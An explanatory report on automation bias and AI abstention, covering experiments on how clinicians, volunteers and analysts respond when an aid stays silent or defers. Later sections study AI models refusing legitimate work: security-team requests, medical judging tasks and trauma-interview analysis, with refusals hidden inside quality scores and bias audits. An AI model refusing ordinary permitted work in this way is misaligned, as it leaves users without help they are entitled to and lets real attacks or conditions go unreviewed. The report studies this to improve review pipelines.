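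The readers in the 2004 experiment had good reason to trust the tool when it marked nothing. In the original trial, each 60-case set had roughly ten unmarked cases, and only one or two of them were cancers. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. The researchers deliberately hid this change, and many readers did not notice it. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial. Security analysts could be in the same position if a model that had answered nearly every alert began to refuse more of them without any change on their screens.

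In both the flight simulator and the mammography experiment (excluding the six cancers that were probably undetectable), people whose aid stayed silent caught about 61% as many problems as people with no aid. The match is a coincidence, but the figure allows a rough estimate of the effect on the invented month from the previous section, where reviewers caught 90% of the 30 unanswered attacks. If a blank screen reduced their catch rate by the same proportion, they would catch about 55%. The process would then catch 82 or 83 of the 100 attacks instead of 93, even though a person had looked at every unanswered alert.

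### Three ways to miss a problem

In their 2009 review, Alberdi and colleagues propose three ways an aid's silence could lead someone to miss a problem. They present these as plausible conjectures and say there may be others.

The simplest explanation is reduced search, in which the person stops looking too soon. A reader who has learned that unmarked films are usually normal may spend less time on them. Reduced search can also happen without any trust in the tool, because a reader who has to dismiss many false marks may run out of time or concentration and miss a cancer elsewhere on the film.

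In explicit diagnostic misuse, a reader notices a suspicious area and considers recalling the patient, but decides against it because the tool has not marked the area. The makers designed the tool to draw attention to areas, not to judge whether they are malignant, and its label warned users not to dismiss a finding because the tool had not marked it. Researchers who watched readers at work still saw some of them use a missing mark as a reason not to recall. A security analyst would make the same mistake by dismissing an odd line in a script because the AI had not listed it.

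The third route is a raised diagnostic threshold, where the person requires stronger signs of a problem before acting without a prompt. A reader who knows that the tool's output is coming may let a borderline case pass at first and wait to see whether the tool marks it. Screening programmes can also handle only so many recalls, so if the tool's marks lead to extra ones, readers may compensate by requiring stronger evidence to recall unmarked cases. This route would be the hardest to find in an audit because no single decision need break a rule or change after the reader sees the output.

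The same remedy won't work for all three. If a team required each reviewer to record a provisional decision before the AI's output appeared, an auditor could detect explicit misuse by checking the log for decisions that changed from "suspicious" to "harmless" after a blank. The rule would also prevent a blank from cutting short the first search. It would do little about a raised threshold, because the reviewer would still know that the AI's output was coming. Alberdi and colleagues add that a more complicated procedure could increase time pressure and make the search worse. Readers in the British trial were already told to examine the films before looking at the tool's output, and the effect on unmarked cancers still appeared.

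Giving unanswered cases to the most skilled staff may not solve the problem either. The handbook chapter reports that the tool did the most harm to the more sensitive readers on difficult cancers, since less sensitive readers would probably have missed those cancers anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites an earlier study by Mosier's group that found more omission errors among experienced pilots than among inexperienced ones.

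Experience seems to help when an aid gives explicit wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experts may well be able to recognise a bad suggestion, but when the aid stays silent, even they have nothing specific to disagree with.

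### Is it complacency?

Skitka's group interpreted omission errors as a loss of vigilance, and many others have attributed them to complacency. Researchers don't agree on how to define or measure complacency, but most definitions include contentment, unawareness of danger and a failure to examine the underlying evidence carefully enough.

Moray objected that the term blames operators when the tool's design is often at fault. Wickens and Dixon questioned whether operators lose vigilance at all. In their account, operators know that the aid is imperfect and choose to depend on it to save their attention for other tasks, particularly when the workload is high. Alberdi and colleagues also argue that much of this behaviour could come from rational decisions. If an aid rarely misses a target, it makes sense to spend less time on cases it has not marked, especially when nobody could examine every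 case in full.

The flight-simulation results only partly support this defence. The gauges were always right, and the students knew it. Any attention they saved by relying on the aid did not improve their tracking. But their mistakes put no real aircraft at risk, and using the aid did raise their total score. The defence is stronger for mammography, where readers had no perfect instrument to consult and a missing mark was evidence that the patient was healthy.

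Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows a system's cues, or its silence, without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence. In the strong form, the person knows about the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. They consider the weak form close to complacency and plausibly negligent, but they exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, so an analyst who has ten seconds for each alert would not count as biased. They also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people who had only one task. This suggests that competing tasks can't be the whole explanation, although a single task can also be demanding.

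The choice of explanation affects what a team should do. A manager who blames complacency will probably order more training, but in Skitka's second experiment training did not reduce omissions. If reliance is a reasonable response to a good aid, the team should focus on making sure that a blank means what people think it means. The argument that reliance is rational holds only if the aid has examined the case. When a hidden refusal or crash prevents that, an analyst can reason sensibly from experience and still dismiss a real attack.

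Karraz and Shahin (2026) propose the name "AI Omission Trust" for the tendency to treat the absence of an alert as positive reassurance. Their paper, *MDEF-AI*, is conceptual and reports no new experiments. They present this tendency as distinct from automation bias, but the distinction depends on limiting automation bias to cases where the AI makes a recommendation, and Skitka's definition already includes omission errors.

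They also argue that a procedure that forces clinicians to commit to their own judgement can't help when the AI gives no alert, because there is no decision point at which to apply it. That seems too strong, since a hospital could require an independent judgement on every case before showing whether the AI gave an alert. Their point about incident records is more convincing. When a doctor misses a disease after an AI has given no warning, the record shows an oversight by the doctor and nothing that would lead an investigator to the AI.

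### Studies of newer AI tools

Recent reader studies have often tested wrong findings instead of missing ones. For example, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) gave nine radiologists 20 scans, half of which included at least one false alarm from aneurysm-detection software (*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*).

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) is a closer comparison. Eight pathologists examined 115 slides of larynx tissue, once with an AI tool and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart. For each slide, the tool named one of four diagnoses, from normal tissue to invasive cancer, and gave a confidence score. The tool raised the pathologists' average sensitivity for invasive cancer from 82.7% to 88.8%. Over the 312 readings of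 cancer slides, misses fell from about 54 to 35.

In 19 of those 35 misses, all on the same six slides, the AI had also failed to identify the cancer. Several of the slides had damaged or awkwardly cut tissue. In five of those 19 readings, the pathologist had correctly diagnosed the cancer without the tool. The tool had given all six slides a low confidence score, but the less experienced pathologists did not consider it, and some accepted a diagnosis of normal tissue or a minor abnormality. As in the flight simulator, results were better overall with the aid, but there were new misses where it failed. However, the AI had given these pathologists a wrong verdict, so the study shows the effect of a false "no cancer here" and not of silence. It also suggests that displaying a warning about uncertainty may not be enough to make people look again.

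The results were more encouraging in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, where a second reader made the final decision after a first reading by either an AI or a person. When the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that reading came from the AI, so people evidently don't defer to AI in every setting. However, this comparison combines false alarms with missed cancers, and the AI gave more false alarms than human readers while matching their sensitivity. The better decisions could therefore come from rejecting the AI's false alarms, which doesn't show that readers would also find the cancers it misses.

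### When the aid says that it has not looked

In the silence experiments, working aids processed the gauges or the mammogram but failed to detect something, and the participants knew this could happen. A refusal that software stores as an empty list looks the same to the analyst, so people will probably treat it the same way. But the experiments are a poor guide to how often people will miss the problem, because half the cases in the mammography set were cancers and the students in the simulator had nothing at stake.

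Unlike silence, an explicit refusal removes the rational basis for reliance, because it shows the analyst that no review took place. An analyst who understands the message should search at least as carefully as someone without an AI, and perhaps more carefully if the refusal seems suspicious. But an analyst who sees forty refusals a day, nearly all on harmless alerts, might start treating them as routine and close the alerts quickly. None of the silence experiments included a condition in which the aid announced that it had not examined the case, so they can't show which reaction is more common. Experiments with explicit deferral messages come closer to testing this, although an abstention gives people different information from a refusal.

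An explicit message might block the three routes to a miss only partly. It should prevent explicit diagnostic misuse, because the analyst no longer has a clean result to use as a reason for dismissing a finding. It could also prevent reduced search if the analyst sees it before deciding how much time to spend. But a raised threshold may already be in place when the message arrives. An analyst who has spent months letting borderline alerts pass unless the AI flagged them may apply the same standard to an alert that the AI refused to read. To measure the message's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to work with no aid, an aid that shows a blank, or one that shows a message that it did not review the case, and then compare how many real problems each group caught among the same unanswered cases.

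## Experiments on what people do when an AI says it is abstaining

Two experiments, one with online volunteers and one with hospital clinicians, have tested whether people who are told that an AI is abstaining make decisions as they would without one. The message made the volunteers more accurate, but the clinicians missed more of the conditions on which the AI had abstained.

### Photographs marked as deferred

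Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online and asked them whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The animals were often far away or partly hidden. Participants first read about the AI model and its deferrals, then practised with its help on ten photographs, nine of which it had classified correctly. Afterwards, they rated 80 photographs on a scale from "definitely no animal present" to "definitely animal present".

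All 80 photographs came from the roughly 1% that the model defers to a person. In a test set of about 150,000, the model was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. The researchers chose the 80 so that the model was right on exactly half.

The researchers varied whether the caption gave the model's prediction and whether it said that the model had deferred. Each participant saw 20 photographs under each of the four combinations. The table shows how often participants were right. The paper's text gives exact figures only for the column without predictions, and the other figures are approximations based on the averages it reports.

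| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |
| Not told | 58.4% | about 56.5% |

Announcing the deferral raised accuracy by 3 points on average, and the gain did not differ significantly between photographs with and without a visible prediction. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, because people and the model tended to fail on the same photographs. A visible prediction added only 5.1 points when the model was right, because most people already agreed with it, but lowered accuracy by 8.7 points when the model was wrong and people were already close to guessing. With a wrong prediction and no deferral notice, people were right 41.9% of the time, which is below chance. Adding the notice brought accuracy back to about chance, so it seems to have cancelled most of the harm.

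Bondi and colleagues suspect that the notice made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. They did not analyse how long people spent on each photograph, which would have helped check this.

Some of the 3.5-point gap in the first column may come from people taking less care over photographs without a notice. Nobody told the participants that the model had deferred on all 80 photographs, so they could have taken a missing notice to mean that it had not deferred. This explanation would make the experiment more relevant to review pipelines, where an analyst may see either an explicit notice or a blank. But it also means that the 58.4% does not measure how people perform without AI.

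The results also combine missed animals with false reports of animals, so a notice that made people report more or fewer animals could change the number missed much more than it changed overall accuracy. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same pattern would appear with other data, uses of AI or more expert participants. They gave the survey to two specialists who work with the Serengeti images, and the notice helped both, although the other differences between conditions were not quite the same as among the other participants.

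### Twenty-eight withheld predictions

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues measured missed problems and false alarms separately in a study of 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians were mostly attending physicians, with some physician assistants, nurse practitioners and doctors in training, and almost all practised hospital medicine. The researchers first posted the study in August 2025 as *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* and later revised and retitled it.

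The team prepared 45 cases from the records of patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous condition in which the lungs can't keep up with the body's needs. The three usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient may have one, several or none of them. Each case included the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Clinicians rated from 0 to 100 how likely each cause was, then chose treatments (antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD). At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to establish the correct answers.

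An AI model had scored all three causes for every patient, making 135 predictions, of which 75% were right. The researchers used the correct answers to choose by hand where the model would abstain, rather than building an algorithm to decide. They chose 28 predictions, spread over 23 patients, of which only about one in ten was right. They included these few correct predictions so that the abstention mechanism would not be perfect. The other 107 predictions were right 91% of the time. The experiment therefore tested a mechanism far better than most real ones, which have to estimate where the model will fail.

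Every clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. Three of the six came from the 23 patients with at least one bad prediction. 125 clinicians were randomly assigned to see every prediction, good or bad. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any of the 28 bad predictions, but still saw the same patient's other scores.

Before starting the AI cases, the second group had to pass a check on what a deferral meant. The correct answer was that the tool might believe either that the patient had the condition or that the patient did not, but was giving no input, so participants should make their own assessment. The two wrong answers were that the tool believed the patient had the condition and that it believed the patient did not. Participants could reread the instructions at any time during the survey.

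### As many missed treatments as with a wrong AI

The table covers only the 28 conditions with bad predictions. It gives the revised analysis, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. (The first version put diagnostic accuracy slightly higher, at 66%, 56% and 64%.)

| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment: correct decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
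| Treatment: needed but not given | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Treatment: given but not needed | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
| Diagnosis: correct decisions | 63% (49–76) | 53% (39–67) | 62% (47–74) |
| Diagnosis: present but missed | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
| Diagnosis: absent but reported | 28% (14–47) | 44% (25–65) | 21% (10–39) |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to give more unneeded treatments and miss more needed ones. When the AI abstained instead, unneeded treatments fell from 55% to about the baseline of 40%, but the extra misses remained. Clinicians who saw the deferral message missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% for clinicians without AI, a statistically significant increase.

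When a patient had one of these conditions, a bad prediction was usually a low score, indicating that the condition was unlikely. Clinicians therefore missed about as many treatments after a message that the AI was abstaining as after a false statement that the patient probably didn't have the disease.

When the AI abstained, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 62%, almost the same as without AI, because they missed more conditions but also diagnosed fewer that were absent. A team that looked only at accuracy could easily overlook the increase in missed conditions. The assumption that people behave as if no AI existed is therefore nearly correct for the number of errors but wrong about their type.

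This result gives a rough estimate for the invented month of security alerts, in which reviewers catch 90% of the 30 unanswered attacks. Clinicians gave 69% of needed treatments without AI and 58% after the AI deferred, or about 84% as many. If the reviewers' catch rate fell by the same proportion, they would catch about 76% of the unanswered attacks, and the whole process would catch 89 of 100 attacks instead of 93. The estimate for a silent aid was 82 or 83. The difference can't be attributed to the message, though, because the experiments on silence used different tasks and people.

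### Why clinicians missed more

Jabbour and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that clinicians took a deferral to mean the diagnosis was absent. The compulsory check makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, since everyone in that group had just chosen the correct meaning. But a person can know what a message means and still feel reassured by it, and the researchers accept that they can't be sure everyone fully understood.

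If clinicians read the message as mild evidence against a disease, they should report that disease less often whether or not the patient has it. Misses would rise and false alarms would fall. Signal detection theory, a standard tool for analysing yes-or-no judgements, can separate this kind of shift from a loss of skill. Let H be the share of present conditions that clinicians report and F the share of absent ones that they wrongly report. The function z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. Then

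discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

caution = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Discrimination measures how well people tell the two kinds of case apart. Caution rises as they become less willing to report a condition.

For diagnosis, H fell from 0.61 without AI to 0.54 under abstention, and F fell from 0.28 to 0.21. Discrimination changed little, from 0.86 to 0.91, while caution rose from 0.15 to 0.35. We would expect this pattern if clinicians treated a deferral as a hint that the condition was absent. For treatment, H fell from 0.69 to 0.58 but F stayed at about 0.40, mostly because discrimination fell from 0.75 to 0.43. Caution rose only slightly. The explanation therefore fits the diagnoses better than the treatments, although only the treatments showed a statistically significant rise in misses. The intervals are so wide that the calculation can only suggest which explanation is more plausible.

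If clinicians did read a deferral as reassurance, they were mistaken, because in these cases it should have made them think the condition was more likely. About half of the 28 withheld conditions were present, compared with roughly a third of all 135 (assuming that "absent" was the more common answer overall), which gives a deferral a likelihood ratio of about 2. This partly reflects how the researchers picked the 28, and no clinician could have worked it out from nine cases.

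Another explanation is that the displayed diagnoses drew attention away from the others. Psychologists call this availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure has a ready explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may think less about pneumonia, which the tool left unscored.

This explanation also predicts fewer reports of the withheld condition, so the overall error rates can't distinguish it from the first. The steady rate of unneeded treatment is evidence against both. The other scores could distinguish them, because crowding out requires a displayed diagnosis that looks likely, while a deferral read as absence should have the same effect even if every other score is low. Another test would be to compare these patients with ones for whom the model withheld all three scores. But the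 28 withheld predictions were spread over 23 patients, so at most two patients could have had all three withheld, and the experiment could hardly have made that comparison.

Jabbour and colleagues also found that clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI). They suggest that this may have pushed clinicians from quick, intuitive judgement towards slower analysis, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Bondi and colleagues also argued that a deferral signals difficulty, but used this to explain why people did better. Neither team tested its explanation, and since the same signal is used to explain both a decline and an improvement, it does little to predict which will occur.

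### Experience with AI, and the order of the cases

Seventy-eight of the clinicians said they had used AI in their practice. Among them, the share of needed treatments missed rose by 2 percentage points when the AI abstained, from 35% to 37%. Among the 181 who were new to AI, it rose by 13 points, from 30% to 43%. A hospital might conclude that staff will learn to handle abstentions once they are used to the software.

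The evidence for a difference between experienced clinicians and the others is weak. The researchers treated the split as exploratory and did not test it for statistical significance. Only 37 experienced clinicians were in the group that saw deferrals, and the interval around their 37% runs from 24% to 52%. Much of the contrast also comes from the experienced group already missing more treatments without AI. The gap nearly disappears for diagnosis, where misses rose by 5 points for the experienced group and 8 for the others.

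Experienced users were also older, more often male, and about half as likely to be physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Professional role doesn't seem to explain the result, because missed treatments rose by 10 points among the assistants and practitioners and by 11 among physicians. But people who choose to use AI at work may differ from their colleagues in ways nobody recorded.

A more serious weakness in the main result is that the three cases without AI always came first, so tiredness, practice or impatience with the survey would show up only in the AI cases. On the 107 mostly correct predictions that stayed visible, clinicians in the abstention group made the right treatment decision 83% of the time, up from 76% without AI. Good advice therefore outweighed any tiredness there, but tiredness could still have affected their decisions on the conditions where they got no help.

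The comparison between the two AI groups avoids this problem because the researchers assigned people to them at random. Missed treatments were 41% in the group that saw the AI's wrong predictions and 42% in the group that had them hidden, while unneeded treatments were 55% and 41%. So the finding that hiding wrong predictions prevented false alarms but not misses doesn't depend on case order, although the team tested each group only against the baseline. Case order could still have affected the finding that clinicians missed more treatments than they would have without AI.

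The clinicians were also reading cases in a survey that took about 20 minutes, with no patient at risk and no way to order another test. Each saw only three or four deferrals on average. Hospital doctors might take more care, or might stop noticing the message after seeing it many times.

### All of the output withheld, or part of it

The most obvious difference between the two experiments is how much the AI withheld. When the wildlife model deferred without showing its prediction, it gave no information about the photograph, and the participant had one question to answer and nothing else on the screen to consider. The clinical tool usually withheld only one score out of three, so the clinician could anchor on the other two and easily treat the missing one as the least important. Jabbour and colleagues point to this difference themselves.

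This explanation is plausible, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it. One used online volunteers and the other used trained clinicians. The volunteers' comparison was a photograph without a notice, in a survey that was openly about AI, while the clinicians' comparison came before they had seen the tool. The results could even be compatible, because the volunteers may also have missed more animals after a deferral notice but made enough fewer false reports that their accuracy still rose.

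If partial abstention is the more dangerous kind, many review pipelines are exposed to it. Suppose a model reviews a code change with ten files, reports on nine and marks the tenth as "not reviewed". The person sees two findings to fix and a list of clean files, and has to notice the line about the tenth file among them. If the review had failed completely, there would be no other results to distract from the failure. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by having the same people judge the same withheld item with and without other results around it.

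### The mix of cases that the AI hands over

People may also respond to the mix of cases an AI defers to them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) began by showing that common deferral methods defer a disproportionate share of rarer cases. They trained three such methods on chest X-rays, with the rarer class making up about 3% of the training images. When set to defer about a tenth of all cases, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class.

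The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. For some participants the two types were equally common, and for others one type made up 90% of the images. People did worse on whichever type was more common. They correctly classified 72% of smooth galaxies when the types were balanced, 62% when smooth galaxies made up 90% of the images, and 79% when they made up 10%.

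Pesenti and colleagues think participants expected a more even mix, so after giving the same answer many times in a row, they began to doubt it and switched, often wrongly. In the lopsided groups, switches after longer runs were less accurate, which supports this explanation, though the researchers call the analysis exploratory. They gave every group the same instructions, so the experiment shows the effect of the mix, not of any message about deferral.

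It is hard to say which way this would push a security analyst. In the invented month, 94% of the unanswered alerts are harmless. If the galaxy result carried over, the analyst would become suspicious of some harmless alerts and catch the attacks fairly well. But Pesenti and colleagues also cite research on visual search, including studies of airport screening and mammography, in which people miss more targets when no more than a tenth of the images contain one. The search experiments are probably the better guide, because reviewing a long script involves looking for something hidden and sorting galaxies into two types does not. If so, analysts would miss more attacks when nearly all the unanswered alerts are false alarms, even if every analyst understood that the AI had abstained.

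### Wording, reasons and repetition

The deferral messages in both main experiments were short and gave no reason. Two studies from autumn 2026 looked at abstentions with an explanation, but neither counted missed problems.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, analysed data from 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. One group received advice every time. The other group read beforehand that the AI would give recommendations only when it judged that its input would help. On two decisions, which the researchers picked at random, this group saw the message "No advice available." The researchers then measured how often people followed the advice on the last two decisions, when everyone received it.

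Among the roughly 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, abstention raised acceptance of the later advice from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop small enough to be chance. The confident group also reported less mental effort. Their willingness to take advice seems to have held steady when the AI sometimes abstained and gradually fallen when it always gave advice.

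All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement. But a review model makes mistakes. If its occasional abstentions make confident analysts more receptive to its other verdicts, those analysts may also accept more of its false clearances. These errors would occur in cases the model did answer, so an audit of the abstentions would miss them.

The stated reason for abstaining may also carry a risk. Someone who has already picked an answer, and who believes that the AI speaks up only when it can help, could reasonably take "No advice available" as a sign that the answer is fine. In a security queue, the same policy would make an abstention reassuring by design. Wolczynski and colleagues warn against giving no explanation, because users may read the silence as failure or arbitrary withholding. They did not test whether users do so, and they leave other reasons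 and wordings to future work.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied whether people received a reason when the AI abstained. Their 599 participants each rated 18 answers to general questions, some correct and some false. For most participants, either two or four of the 18 were statements that the AI was unable to answer. The researchers call these statements refusals, but they are abstentions in the sense used here, because the reasons, when given, were that the AI had found too little information or conflicting information.

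When abstentions were rare, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When they were twice as common, the increase, from 1.24 to 1.41, was not statistically significant. It made no difference which of the two reasons people saw. People also rated the AI's other answers as no more accurate than those of an AI that always answered. This is some evidence against the idea that users will see an abstaining system as careful and trust its remaining verdicts more.

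Satisfaction is a poor measure of vigilance, since a dissatisfied analyst might search more carefully. Still, giving a reason for abstaining stopped making much difference at four abstentions in 18, and a busy review queue could easily produce more than four in an hour. People also preferred false answers to abstentions, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so a company that designed its reviewer to please users would get one that favors false answers over abstentions.

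The reasons for abstaining in both studies concerned the AI's knowledge or the usefulness of its advice. Neither study tested the kind of message an analyst would need when an alert triggers a safety filter, for example that the filter had stopped the review before the model produced a verdict.

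## Measurements of how often models refuse or fail, and on which cases

Researchers who count refusals find that they cluster on particular subjects, such as malware, infectious disease and gun violence. Refusal rates also vary widely between models, and one model can decline a quarter of the cases in a set while another declines none. A pipeline that closes refused cases will therefore lose the most cases on those subjects. It is harder to establish whether refused cases are also more likely to contain a real problem, and most of these studies did not set out to measure that.

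### Requests from a cyber defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring refusals in the work of a security team. It analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Each conversation was one legitimate request and one reply. The models refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

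The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a computer's settings more secure), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment and 18.9% about incident response. They refused no requests about log analysis. A triage team using such a model might therefore get a verdict on every alert that consists of log entries, but no verdict on about a third of those that come with a suspicious script.

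Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 30.5% of requests containing one of eleven security-sensitive words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. But the published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained such a word and that these account for roughly 37 of the 291 refusals, so nearly nine in ten refusals involved none of the words. Classifiers trained to predict refusals from the listed words and statements of authorization did little better than guessing, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those using a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83. A team therefore can't expect to predict refusals by scanning its alerts for security-sensitive words.

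Models refused 21.8% of requests in which users stated their authorization, for example by saying that they were on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of requests without such a statement. Users who stated their authorization might have asked for riskier things, so the researchers had a model rewrite their requests to remove the statement but keep the technical content. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the statement itself caused much of the difference. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them. If so, a pipeline that opens every request with "you are an authorized security reviewer" could be causing some of its own refusals. The study also reports a 50% refusal rate for requests with both a sensitive word and a statement of authorization, but this figure deserves little weight because, judging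 from the other published rates, it appears to be based on about ten requests.

The counts of refusals are also rough. A program matched phrases such as "I'm unable to" and warnings about misuse, and the researchers counted vague or partial help as refusal too. In a sample of 200 replies, the program found refusals in 50% and human readers in 35%, so Campbell and colleagues call their rates upper bounds. They may not be, because the sample contained a far higher share of refusals than the full set. The agreement figures imply that the program missed about 5 refusals among the 100 sampled replies it marked as non-refusals. If it missed the same share of the roughly 2,100 replies it marked that way in the full set, its misses would about cancel its false alarms.

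The rates describe three models from 2024, which newer ones have since replaced. The researchers labelled requests by task and wording, but not by whether the file or log contained an attack. They can therefore show that the models refuse malware analysis more often than log analysis, but not whether the models refuse real malware more often than harmless files that resemble it.

### Identical prompts, different models

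In one test by Bellibatlu and colleagues, 25 models judged which of two medical passages better answered a query about COVID-19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of the calls, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 22 other judges declined none. The researchers counted only refusals that the provider had flagged, so a refusal written in ordinary text would be counted as unreadable output instead. Such refusals could make up at most 1% of Haiku's replies on this task, because only 1% were unreadable.

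Sonnet's 1,000 calls produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 replies that the software couldn't parse. Counting the refusals as format errors would give an error rate of 41.7%. The true rate, among calls that Sonnet did not refuse, was 22.4%. An engineer who believed the higher number might rewrite the format instructions, which would not fix the refusals.

Bellibatlu and colleagues gave each judge every item in two different wordings, and they warn that a change of wording can affect whether a judge answers at all. The wording seems to have made little difference to Sonnet's refusals. Sonnet refused at least once in 130 of its 500 pairs of calls, and 249 times in total, so it declined both versions in about 119 pairs and only one version in about 11. Asking again in other words would therefore have recovered few of the missing verdicts.

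General tests of over-refusal can miss gaps like these. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with unsafe ones. The lab has results for 81 models and lists the test as saturated, which usually means that it no longer separates the best models. Specialist material still separates them. *RefusalBench* identifies nine models that refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous biology prompts, but the share of harmless biology prompts they refuse ranges from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6.

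A published safety score may not help a team choose an AI reviewer. The Artificial Analysis index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and deliberately leaves out areas where the right response depends largely on context. That is a reasonable way to rate a model for the public, but security and medical reviews mostly involve legitimate requests about unpleasant material.

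A model can fail differently depending on how it is called. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Haiku both through direct API calls and through an agent harness, software that runs the model as an agent and here gave it fifty items at a time. With direct calls, up to 3.1% of replies were unreadable, depending on the task. The harness produced no unreadable replies, but one batch was missing eight answers. The researchers rejected that batch and ran it again, because the gap would have shifted every later answer onto the wrong item. In a review queue, the same fault could close a real attack with the next alert's verdict.

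### Quality scores that hide refusals

*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) found that heavy refusals did not show up as poor results when models analysed interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. The models listed the themes in each excerpt, and the researchers compared these lists with themes that human readers had identified. Across 118 experiments with different prompts and ways of dividing the text, the models refused 44% of requests on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. For some of the men, refusals removed up to 65% of the account.

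The models most often refused descriptions of violence. They also tended to refuse passages about sex and race, and they almost always refused when a man's own speech included a racial slur. The interviews had set out to explore several of these subjects. Both models were small versions of Llama run on university servers, so no provider's filter was involved, but the results may not apply to larger or newer models.

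The refusal rate had almost no correlation with either of the study's quality scores, and the best runs found a match for all eleven of the human readers' final themes. A theme such as masculinity comes up in many passages, so a model can skip several and still find it. The models also produced about 3,000 themes per experiment on average, which made a match more likely. In an alert queue, however, the evidence of an attack may appear in a single alert, so a model that skips that alert can miss the attack.

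Including refusals in a score can make matters worse. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examined audits for bias in the text models write about different groups of people. Auditors often discard refusals before scoring. The researchers prompted three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, and collected 360 responses on attitudes and 360 on practical decisions such as housing assistance. All 154 confirmed refusals came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B. On attitudes, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15. On practical decisions, it refused 58 and 33, a ratio of 1.76.

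An audit that drops these responses can't detect that the model refuses one group more often. Kashif and colleagues put them back and ran seven scoring tools, three based on word lists or a trained classifier and four on language models. None detected the difference. The tools that could tell biased text from unbiased text mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased, so the unequal refusals became a hidden false negative in the bias audit. One judge had flagged responses about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as those about Americans, and adding the refusals lowered this to 2.03. The group that Llama had refused more often therefore appeared to be treated better than before.

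One word list did seem to detect the problem, but the researchers traced this to its entry for "can", which matched "can't" in every refusal. Their refusal detector also initially missed 20 of the 91 refusals on practical decisions, because Llama's output used a curly apostrophe in "can't" and the detector matched only a straight one. All 20 concerned North Koreans, and leaving them out lowered the ratio from 1.76 to 1.15. A review pipeline that recognises refusals by their wording could miss cases in the same way.

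Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group alongside the bias score for completed responses. A triage team could likewise report a refusal rate for each type of alert, since a model with an overall refusal rate of 12% may still refuse a third of all scripts.

### Refused tasks marked as failed

Capability tests have a similar problem, because a model that refuses a task gets the same mark as one that tries and fails. In October 2025 the AI Security Institute published an analysis of 6,390 transcripts from its cybersecurity tests. Nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025 by two unnamed developers, had each attempted all 71 tasks ten times. Each task required the model to break into or take apart a system and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The headline score was the share of tasks that a model solved at least once.

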